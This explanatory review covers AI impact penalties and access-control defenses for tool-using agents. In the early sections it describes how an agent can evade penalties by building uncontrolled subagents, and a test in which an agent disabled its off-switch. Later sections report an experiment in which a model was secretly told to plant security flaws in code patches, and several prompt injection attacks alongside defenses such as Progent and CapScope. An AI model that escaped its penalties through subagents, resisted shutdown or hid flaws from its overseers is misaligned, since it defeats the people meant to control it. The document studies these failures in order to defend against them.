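Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never actually pursues. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

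Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal. The agent's score is its task reward minus *λ* times this penalty, divided by the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) so that the units don't matter.

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could expect 10 on one auxiliary goal and 4 on the other. If an action raises the 4 to 7, the penalty is 3, and dividing by the original total of 14 gives 0.21. With *λ* at 0.67, the default value in their experiments, the agent's reward for that action drops by 0.14.

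The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down could expect to do better at nearly every goal by hiding in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

The designers don't have to know which side effects matter. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and in a small grid world five such goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that an action that closes off one goal usually closes off many others, probably including whatever the designers wanted.

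In a test called Correction, however, the version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent gives later rewards slightly less weight (a factor of 0.996 per step), disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though the agent is really choosing between staying on and being switched off. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing what happens after several steps of inaction.

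### Subagents

AUP has no stated exemption, but its formula covers only the agent's own abilities. It leaves out whatever another machine can do, even if the agent built that machine. Armstrong develops this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

His example is a robot in a grid world that earns its reward at a blue button. A red button represents the single auxiliary goal. Suppose the robot could expect 10 on that goal. It assembles a second robot, a subagent, and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes. At every step of the construction, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty is

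|10 − 10| = 0.

Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing (∅) at every step. The formula then compares ∅ with itself, so the penalty stays at zero. The subagent might be able to get 1,000 on the auxiliary goal, but the formula doesn't include that number.

This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could order the subagent to the red button, giving that order would be one of the robot's own possible actions, and its attainable value would rise above 10.

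The trick depends partly on the stepwise baseline. If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot never acted, the robot can't reset the comparison by doing nothing later, so the subagent has to respect some limits. It can't press the red button, because the robot's expected reward on the auxiliary goal would rise as the subagent approached. But it can walk past the button without pressing it. The robot would be penalized for doing the same, because being near the button would give it the power to press it.

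A penalty on lost ability is harder to evade. In one version, the robot can build a mobile subagent only by giving away its own legs. It then can't reach the red button itself, so it is penalized unless the subagent will still obey it. Armstrong compares three measures on this basis, against a baseline in which the agent never acts. "Twenty billion questions", from his work with Levinstein, tracks a huge list of facts about the world.

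| Measure | What it penalizes | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the listed facts | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Loss of access to possible states | Yes | No |
| AUP | Gains or losses in ability on auxiliary goals | Probably | Mostly |

Twenty billion questions does well because it doesn't matter who changes the facts. But Armstrong finds that a subagent can neutralize all three impact measures when they use the stepwise baseline.

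Even the favorable results have limits. Naiff and Goel note that a subagent can still make the agent more powerful under relative reachability, and that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things while keeping every state reachable. Arbital describes a problem with measures that compare the world with and without the agent. On its first task, an AI builds a backup that would take over if it failed. On the next task, each of the two calculates that the other would have done the work anyway, so each finds that it has almost no impact. The AI creates this gap in the measure itself, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately used a similar one in their asteroid design.

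Extending AUP to cover a subagent's abilities would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that even a boulder could serve as one if the robot could set it rolling in the right direction. A boulder has no choices, so it makes no sense to ask how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal. A reader proposed deleting the comparison with inaction, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula can't distinguish a subagent from a person. Naiff and Goel add that the agent might not need to build anything, because it could persuade a person to do the work. Persuasion is easier for the purchasing agent, which can already write to the staff.

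Armstrong concludes more generally that an agent can evade any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself. A robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could pass the red button without becoming able to press it. With many auxiliary goals, the agent would have to satisfy many constraints at once, and Armstrong has no proof that it always could. But the agent only needs to reduce the penalty, and he found several workable designs himself.

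### Turner's reply

Turner responded in 2020 by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. He argues that agents mostly seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, so penalizing an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal removes the motive. An agent might fool a measure of its ability to survive, for example by building a machine that would restrain it if it ever pursued survival. The same trick wouldn't work for its own goal, because anything that lowered its measured ability to achieve that goal would also lower its actual ability.

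His revised penalty is

*λ* × max(*V*(after *a*) − *V*(after ∅), 0) / (*V*(now) − *Q*(now, ∅)),

where *V* is the most the agent could expect to achieve on its own goal from that point on. The formula penalizes only gains. Dividing by the cost of doing nothing keeps the penalty from shrinking to almost zero when the agent is already so powerful that nothing changes *V* very much. In the Correction test, the original version disabled its off-switch at any *λ* up to 1, and the revised one did so only up to 0.125.

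The revised formula also exempts reward that the agent collects immediately, since otherwise it would penalize the agent for doing its job. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this exemption is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as it can in a single step. A purchasing agent that earned its whole reward when it placed an order would receive no penalty for that order, whatever harm the order did, as long as it didn't make the agent better at earning future rewards.

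Nor does the formula stop subagents. Suppose the agent will finish a subagent on turn 10, or on turn 11 if it pauses once. It programs the subagent to keep both of them idle for a turn if it is ready on turn 10, and to start immediately if it is ready on turn 11. Either way, the subagent starts work on turn 12, and the agent can expect 900 on its goal. If some other action would have been worth 910, and one ignores discounting and immediate reward, the penalty for continuing to build is

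*λ* × (900 − 900) / (910 − 900) = 0.

Afterwards the agent does nothing, and the penalty stays at zero. Armstrong raised this objection, which Turner credits to a reader called Ofer. The weakness resembles the one in the off-switch test, where the agent could do next turn what it hadn't done this turn, so the formula measured little difference between acting and waiting.

Turner largely accepted the point. The problem had persisted through all his other changes, which he took as evidence that it was harder than the other problems, though he would be surprised if it proved fatal. His reply therefore closes the gap between the auxiliary goals and the agent's real goal, but the comparison with inaction can still be manipulated.

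### Calibrating the penalty

Overman and Bayati keep the structure of AUP but replace the agent's abilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other method that produces a number. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and for a cautious baseline action. The method can therefore be used with language models, for which nobody can calculate the *Q* values. Building a subagent also does not automatically escape the penalty, because an overseer that recognizes the plan can give it a different score from the baseline.

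After each action, the method updates the weight by the rule

*λ*(next) = *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*),

where *α* is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will accept and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. A bad outcome raises the weight and a good one lowers it slightly. Let *λ̄* be a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline action. Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions, the average loss is at most

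*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*n*,

even if an adversary chooses the situations. With *λ̄* = 3, a starting weight *λ*₀ of 0 and *η* = 0.3, the extra term is 11/*n*. That is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and one point after 1,100.

The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from it. Delays and random errors in observing the losses do little damage in the long run, but a consistent bias can keep the true loss rate above the target indefinitely. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so it is little help against rare catastrophes. The designers still have to define a loss, which openly relies on human judgment about which outcomes are bad, and any harm the definition misses is in effect exempt.

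In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten calls, each with four random files from the project. The baseline was the least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
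|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely matched its targets, but at the 5 percent target it gained only 2.3 of the 17 points that separate the baseline from the unrestricted agent. A perfect reviewer could have accepted the thorough patch in the 45 percent of cases where it was clean, so much of the shortfall comes from overseers who couldn't tell which patches were flawed.

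The results were similar in two text adventure games with ethical choices, where a 10 percent target reduced violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent in one game and from 30.0 to 8.2 percent in the other. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a grid world where the number of animals the agent might harm changed with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The calibrated agent earned more by taking more risks in winter, when there were fewer animals to harm.

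Calibrating the weight can't make up for overseers who don't see the flaw. If a flawed patch is worth 0.5 more to the agent than the baseline and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 0.1, the weight on that difference has to reach 5 before the agent gives up the patch. If the difference is 0.01, the weight has to reach 50. If the overseers score the two identically, the agent will choose the flawed patch over the baseline at any weight.

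## The case for least privilege

Limiting an agent's access can prevent harm that an impact penalty misses because neither the formula nor an overseer can detect it. If the purchasing agent has no connection to the office's bank account, it can't make a transfer, and nobody has to work out beforehand which transfers would be harmful.

Such limits follow from least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, long before anyone had to apply it to programs that choose their own actions.

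The strongest argument for least privilege is that nobody can misuse a permission the agent never received. This holds whether the agent has bad goals of its own or is obeying a stranger's email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that only has to summarize a message. If it can also send, forward and delete mail while it reads text that an attacker wrote, safety depends on the model refusing the attacker's instructions. Without those tools, it doesn't matter whether the model refuses. Training can make refusals more frequent, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

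*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) adds a reason for least privilege that applies even when there is no attacker. Developers train agents on measures that only approximate what they want, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. The trained model is therefore a poor place to enforce limits on an agent's privileges.

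### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at five levels. The last column shows what each could mean for the purchasing agent.

| Level | What the limit covers | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | While it adds up last month's spending, it has no order form |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | It can't place an order while it is still comparing prices |
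| Arguments | The details of each call | The order must be for the paper that someone requested, sent to the office, for under $60 |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | The inbox tool returns items and quantities, without bank details or unrelated messages |
| Delegation | What a subagent receives | A subagent that compares prices can read the catalog but can't order |

The office has to leave the order form open, so much of the protection comes from the limit on arguments. The $500 weekly budget is one such limit, but a loose one. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a $500 cap on an agent's payments doesn't mean it may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. The data limit reduces leakage because the agent can't copy an email into a delivery note if it never received the email.

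Access tends to grow unnoticed when agents delegate. The main agent may give a subagent a short description of its subtask along with a credential for everything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to prevent this in coding agents. The software limits access for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and subagents can receive only access within that limit. Because the limit is set first, text that an attacker planted in the repository cannot raise it.

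None of the five levels stops the agent from telling the manager that a false invoice is genuine, because writing to the manager is part of its job. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general limit of its system, which can't defend against attacks that need no more access than the task does.

A more practical objection is that developers can't foresee what a flexible agent will need. People want agents that can work out the steps themselves, and Surapani and colleagues think this tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, 9 of 35 participants controlled both the data their agents could access and the tools they could use. Mistakes in an access policy can also open new security holes or break the agent, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled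 AI Agents* (2026). Several recent systems therefore try to work out the limits automatically and tighten them while the agent runs.

### Hiding risky tools until a step needs them

Iyer and Babu call their method risk-aware causal gating. It requires a contract for each tool, which lists the facts the tool needs before it can run, the facts it establishes, its risk level, and any authorization it requires. A contract for the order form might require a product number and the fact "manager confirmed", and give the tool a high risk level. At each step, the system then chooses which tools the agent can see:

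1. It searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal.
2. It takes the tools that come next in that chain.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If nothing remains, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could obtain the authorization, such as a request for confirmation. If no trusted tool can do this, it withholds the risky tool and asks for outside help.

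The cost of a chain is

Σ *cᵢ* + *λ* Σ *rᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is the cost of using tool *i* (1 in the experiments) and *rᵢ* is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The weight *λ* plays much the same part as in an impact penalty. Suppose the third floor needs toner. The agent could buy some in one high-risk step, or find a spare cartridge in two low-risk steps and reserve it in a medium-risk one. At *λ* = 0.5, buying costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the spare costs 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the system plans to buy. At *λ* = 2 the costs are 9 and 5, and it plans to use the spare.

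Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. They attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded injections, for a total of 240 attacks. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed an injection whenever it could see the tool the attacker wanted, so it was more vulnerable than any real model could be.

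| How the system chose the visible tools | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tools in the chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

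A badly chosen weight *λ* does less damage here than in an impact penalty, where it can make the agent dangerous. Step 3 hides unauthorized tools whatever the weight, so a low one only makes the agent less useful. At *λ* = 0.5, the system kept choosing short routes through tools it then had to withhold, and failed half of the tasks that required authorization.

The design nearly guarantees the zero rate of successful attacks, since an agent can't call a tool that the software blocks. The completion figures are more informative, though Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves and haven't yet tried the method on anyone else's. The 25 percent rate for the filter that ignores risk is the share of the 80 tasks in which they had placed a dangerous shortcut. Tests with seven real language models produced the same rates, 25 percent without the gate and zero with it, and the models completed every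 task that required authorization. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test forced the model to choose a tool at each step, which may explain why all seven behaved alike.

The gate can't be more reliable than the facts that open it. When Iyer and Babu let injected text set the authorization fact, attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time, the same as without the gate. For the purchasing agent, "manager confirmed" would have to come from the manager, not from an email claiming the manager had agreed. The gate also doesn't check a call's arguments, so once the manager has confirmed an order, the delivery note can still contain the whole inbox.

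With causal gating, developers don't have to predict which tasks will need the order form, but the method requires them to describe every tool correctly.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, ask less of developers. Before deployment, their system finds the agent's tools by reading its code and watching test runs. It gives a high-risk label to tools that change something outside the agent and a low-risk label to those that only read. While the agent runs, it proposes tool calls at each step, and the system responds as follows:

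- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent gets all the low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal is mixed, it gets the low-risk tools and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A language model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress. The filter alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent, which could propose only a payment and be given the payment tool. The judge isn't given the agent's reasoning, which the attacker may have influenced, but another model writes the summary partly from tool outputs, where attackers plant their text. AgenTRIM therefore still relies on a model's judgment for high-risk calls, whereas causal gating relies on a recorded fact.

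The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions that contain an injection. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3 to 2.3 percent. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.1 to 77.1 percent without attacks and from 60.4 to 69.2 percent under attack. This increase is surprising for a restriction, and probably comes from the progress summaries, since the agent often got stuck calling one tool repeatedly and completed noticeably fewer tasks when Betser and colleagues removed the summaries. The system took about 1.8 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost twice as much.

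Most of the remaining successful attacks used the same injection, which asked the agent to visit a particular website. It appeared in all 21 messaging tasks and worked about half the time, because the tool for fetching web pages only reads and so was labeled low-risk. But requesting a page also sends data to whoever runs the site, so a reading tool can be a leakage route. Labeling every tool high-risk isn't a good solution, because Betser and colleagues found that the agent then completed far fewer tasks.

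### Deriving the limits from the task

Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and what arguments it may pass to them. A language model writes the rules, and software outside the model checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows. The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written.

The rules then change as the agent learns more. Suppose the request is "Order what Dana asked for in Monday's email." The first rules allow the agent only to find that email. Dana wants two boxes of paper, so the model proposes a rule that allows an order. This widens the agent's access, so it needs approval. When the agent finds the product number, the model limits the rule to that product. This narrows access, so it takes effect automatically. If a supplier's web page contains an instruction to send the inbox to a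 stranger, a rule allowing this would also widen access, and the approver can refuse it.

A language model proposes the changes, but it doesn't decide which of them count as widening. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An automated logic solver checks this by looking for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. Lowering the price limit from $60 to $40 creates no such call, but raising it to $80 does, because the new rules would allow a $70 order. Between approvals, the agent's access can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that writes the rules. The office can also add fixed rules that no task can override, such as a ban on orders over $500.

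Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The 1.0 percent isn't directly comparable with AgenTRIM's 2.3 percent because the unprotected agents in the two studies had very different attack success rates.

In these tests, a simulated user approved every widening of the rules. The results show that the model was good at writing rules, but they don't show the benefit of the guarantee, which only matters when someone might refuse. The first set of rules, with no updates, already reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. Refusing every widening gave a slightly lower rate than approving every one, and a careful human reviewer brought it down to zero.

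*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the model to loosen the rules when it updates them. Shi and colleagues tested attacks designed to do this, again with automatic approval, and found that they raised the success rate only marginally, which is some reassurance about careless approvers. However, models are less dependable at judging access in general. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce the excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of the needed ones.

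MiniScope, a system from 2025, starts from permissions that online services already define. Most services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account elsewhere. Some OAuth permissions include others; for example, full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope uses these relationships to arrange the permissions in a hierarchy, then calculates the least permissive set that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. Nobody has to write the policy by hand, which matters because developers can't foresee each task.

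But there may be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. To check an invoice, for example, the purchasing agent might need access to either the shared mailbox or the folder where staff save copies. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weight somebody assigned to each.

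OAuth permissions are also too broad for many tasks. A bank can ask whether the agent may make transfers, but usually not whether it may send $100 to Bob. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer permissions wouldn't solve this, because the details often depend on information the agent hasn't looked up yet. Their system, PAuth, lets each service independently determine which call to expect.

Their main example is the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short piece of code, and ordinary software extracts the one transfer Chase should expect, which is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay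 $301 or pay anyone else, Chase asks the user. This resembles Lampson's masking, where the customer computes the bill.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out details or told the agent to look for them in a file or message. After the researchers filled in those details, all 100 tasks ran without interruption.

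Someone writing a test can easily fill in the details of a task, but filling them in is much of what people want an agent to do. If the purchasing agent's task is to order whatever staff request by email, the supplier can't derive the order from the task, and the user would have to approve each order. PAuth is therefore most precise on tasks where the user has already made the decisions. It also requires every service to receive the text of the task and assumes that the text is unambiguous.

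Ambiguous requests are a problem for any system that derives access from them. "Keep the office supplied" could justify almost any order. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated request could produce broader access than the user intended. PAuth addresses this by having the agent restate the task and the user confirm it before anything runs. The experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoid interpreting requests by giving each task a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, which the model can't add to. But somebody then has to write a list for every task, which again requires predicting what access the task will need.

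### Refusals and approvals

A system that limits access will sometimes refuse a call that the task needs, and users may widen access in response. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests lead to fatigue and to broad, saved permissions. Claude Code's option to permanently allow an unlisted host makes it easy to grant such permissions.

Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a long series of small calls and will turn on automatic approval instead. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. PAuth replaces these decisions with one decision about the task, which works as long as the user reads the task carefully. Progent prompts the user only for rule changes that widen the agent's permissions, which were 6 percent of all rule changes on AgentDojo. Causal gating prompts the user only when the next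 tool is risky, and AgenTRIM leaves the decision to its judge instead of the user.

These designs should reduce fatigue, but Sharma and colleagues ran no study with users, so we know little about how real users would respond. The careful reviewer who reduced Progent's attack rate to zero was assumed to have strong security awareness and never to allow payments to arbitrary recipients. An office manager who has approved forty harmless orders might not examine the next one closely.

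Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from limiting access over a permission's whole life. If the manager lets the agent use a second supplier to buy one printer, a check on each call would still approve an order from that supplier next month. PAuth leaves no permission behind when a task ends, whereas a remembered approval stays until someone removes it.

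Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the risk. Low-risk reading would need only narrow credentials and a log, medium-risk actions would need a check by the service itself, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need fresh approval from a person. The purchasing agent could then look up prices without a prompt, and the manager would see only the high-risk decisions. But someone still has to decide what counts as low-risk, and most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM used a tool labeled low-risk.

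## The confused deputy and the case for capability-based security

Least privilege limits a program to the access it needs, but the program can still do damage if someone else chooses what it uses that access on. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

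Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's staff made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. For access to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write any file in SYSX.

The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. The bills were lost in four steps:

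1. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the bills.

Checking the compiler's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the same genuine compiler both recorded the statistics and destroyed the bills. The two actions differed in whose instructions the compiler was following, but its request to the operating system contained only a file name.

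Hardy considers making the compiler check the name instead. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and it couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. Refusing BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff added the license without changing that code.

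Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between them. If the compiler had chosen the user's authority, its request to open BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and some needed authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

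### Joining the name to the right

The license is an example of ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro define this in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program requests a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any credentials.

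Systems that use access lists separate the name of a thing from the right to use it. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, so programs need another way to refer to the file, usually a name that anyone can type. At Tymshare, the compiler used its own access rights on a file that the user had named.

A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and permits its use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability to STAT and receives another from the user for the output file. It writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A user who has no access to BILL has no capability for it to give the compiler, and can't make the compiler overwrite the file just by supplying its name.

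The compiler still has to use each capability for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who tries every key in a door can be confused just as easily as someone with ambient authority. The advantage of capabilities is that each one arrives as part of a particular request, so a well-written program can tell what it is for.

Capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller, although Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage. Hardy was less impressed by systems that added capabilities on top of older access rules. These systems sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

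### Weaker capabilities and revocation

The holder of a capability can make a weaker one and pass that on instead. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, gives the example of a program that can read and write a whole file system. The program creates a wrapper that can only read one folder and gives the wrapper to another program. If the original capability permits the set of actions *A*, the wrapper permits a smaller set *A*′, and anything made from the wrapper permits at most *A*′, so passing it on can't increase access.

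Miller and colleagues use a method from 1974 to show that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to a common belief. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She creates a forwarder that passes messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability to the forwarder, and keeps the switch that turns it off. After she turns it off, Bob still has his capability but can't use it to reach Carol. If he gave a copy to Ted, Ted loses access too.

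Alice also needs a capability to Bob before she can send him anything. So a group of programs with no capability to anything outside it can't pass its access to outsiders, but it might still leak information through covert channels like the ones Lampson described.

The purchasing agent could have the same weakness as the compiler. Suppose the office divides the weekly $500 among its departments, and each request names the department that should pay. The agent's login can charge any of them. A stranger who emails a request and names the design department is like the user who typed the name of the billing file. The supplier's website accepts the agent's valid login and charges the design department.

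With capabilities, the agent would have no general right to spend. The manager would hold a capability to the whole budget and make weaker ones from it, such as one that lets Dana in design spend up to $60 on paper this week. Dana would attach it to her request, and the agent would use it to pay for her order. A stranger could still name the design department but would have nothing to attach. If Dana left the company, the manager could switch off her capability and every copy of it.

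### Language models as deputies

An agent that reads strangers' text while it holds a user's credentials fits Hardy's pattern well. The stranger has no access to the user's accounts but can suggest an action to the agent. The service that receives the agent's request can check only the user's credentials. Semgrep adds that ambient authority accumulates as users connect more tools. An agent connected to files, a database, email and a shell can use all four, so text in an email can lead to a shell command.

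The confused deputy analogy fits the solution less well than the problem. Hardy's compiler was confused because it couldn't specify which authority to use. Once it could, its fixed code would use the right one every time. A language model has no such fixed rule. It chooses a tool or token each time, and hostile text in its input can affect the choice. If the purchasing agent has two open requests, an instruction hidden in one could cause it to pay with the capability that Dana attached to the other. The agent could also spend Dana's $60 on the wrong paper.

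David C of the NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his advice to reduce the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Capabilities can greatly reduce the impact of prompt injection, though they don't make the model any harder to persuade.

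*Authority Is Not a String* describes a coding-agent experiment in which a main agent divided each repair among three subagents: one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. The researchers planted instructions to take actions that looked like ordinary project work, such as changing a source file, but weren't needed for the repair. Forbidding all source edits would have stopped some of these attacks, but also the repair. Their system, CapScope, gave each subagent its own permissions, so the one that ran the tests could read hostile test output but couldn't edit the source.

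They compared four sets of rules on five small Python repairs, with the text planted in five different places and three trials of each combination:

| Access rules | Attacks that worked | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
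| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but it seldom had the permission it needed. Repeated attempts after a refusal account for some of the extra time.

All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. *Authority Is Not a String* attributes such failures either to permissions broader than the subtask needed or to planted text that influenced how the main agent described the subtask, and therefore which permissions the subagent received. The second route is a new form of the confused deputy problem, since the main agent hands over a capability that an outsider chose. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3.5-flash.

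In CapScope, the model refers to files by name, and software outside the model checks each name against the permissions of the agent that used it. CapScope therefore isn't a capability system in Hardy's full sense, but its design has one advantage for language models. If a capability were a secret code in the text the model reads, a planted instruction could get the model to send the code to a stranger.

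Semgrep proposes a more literal version, in which an agent requests a token for each task and attaches it to every tool call. A token for summarizing quarterly reports might let the agent read one folder until a set time. During the transition, however, servers would accept calls without a token and fall back on ambient authority, the sort of mixture Hardy warned about. An attacker could then bypass the token's limits just by getting the agent to leave it out.

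### Checking the values in a call

Much of the writing on agents uses the word "capability" in a different sense. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools to show an agent. A tool exposed this way is not a capability in the security sense, because it doesn't specify what the agent may use it on. An agent with a refund tool can name any customer and any amount, much as the compiler could name any file in SYSX.

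Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely used packages to find out what happens between a model's request and the action. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, all three restrict which tools the model can use, but none checks whether the particular values in a call are authorized:

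- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add human approval, but it isn't on by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it whatever arguments the model supplied.
- Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the user's Stripe key can limit access further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment.

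A format check can reject an account number with letters in the wrong place, but the attacker's real account number would pass. The audit covers only the defaults in public code, and Stripe may run further checks on its own servers.

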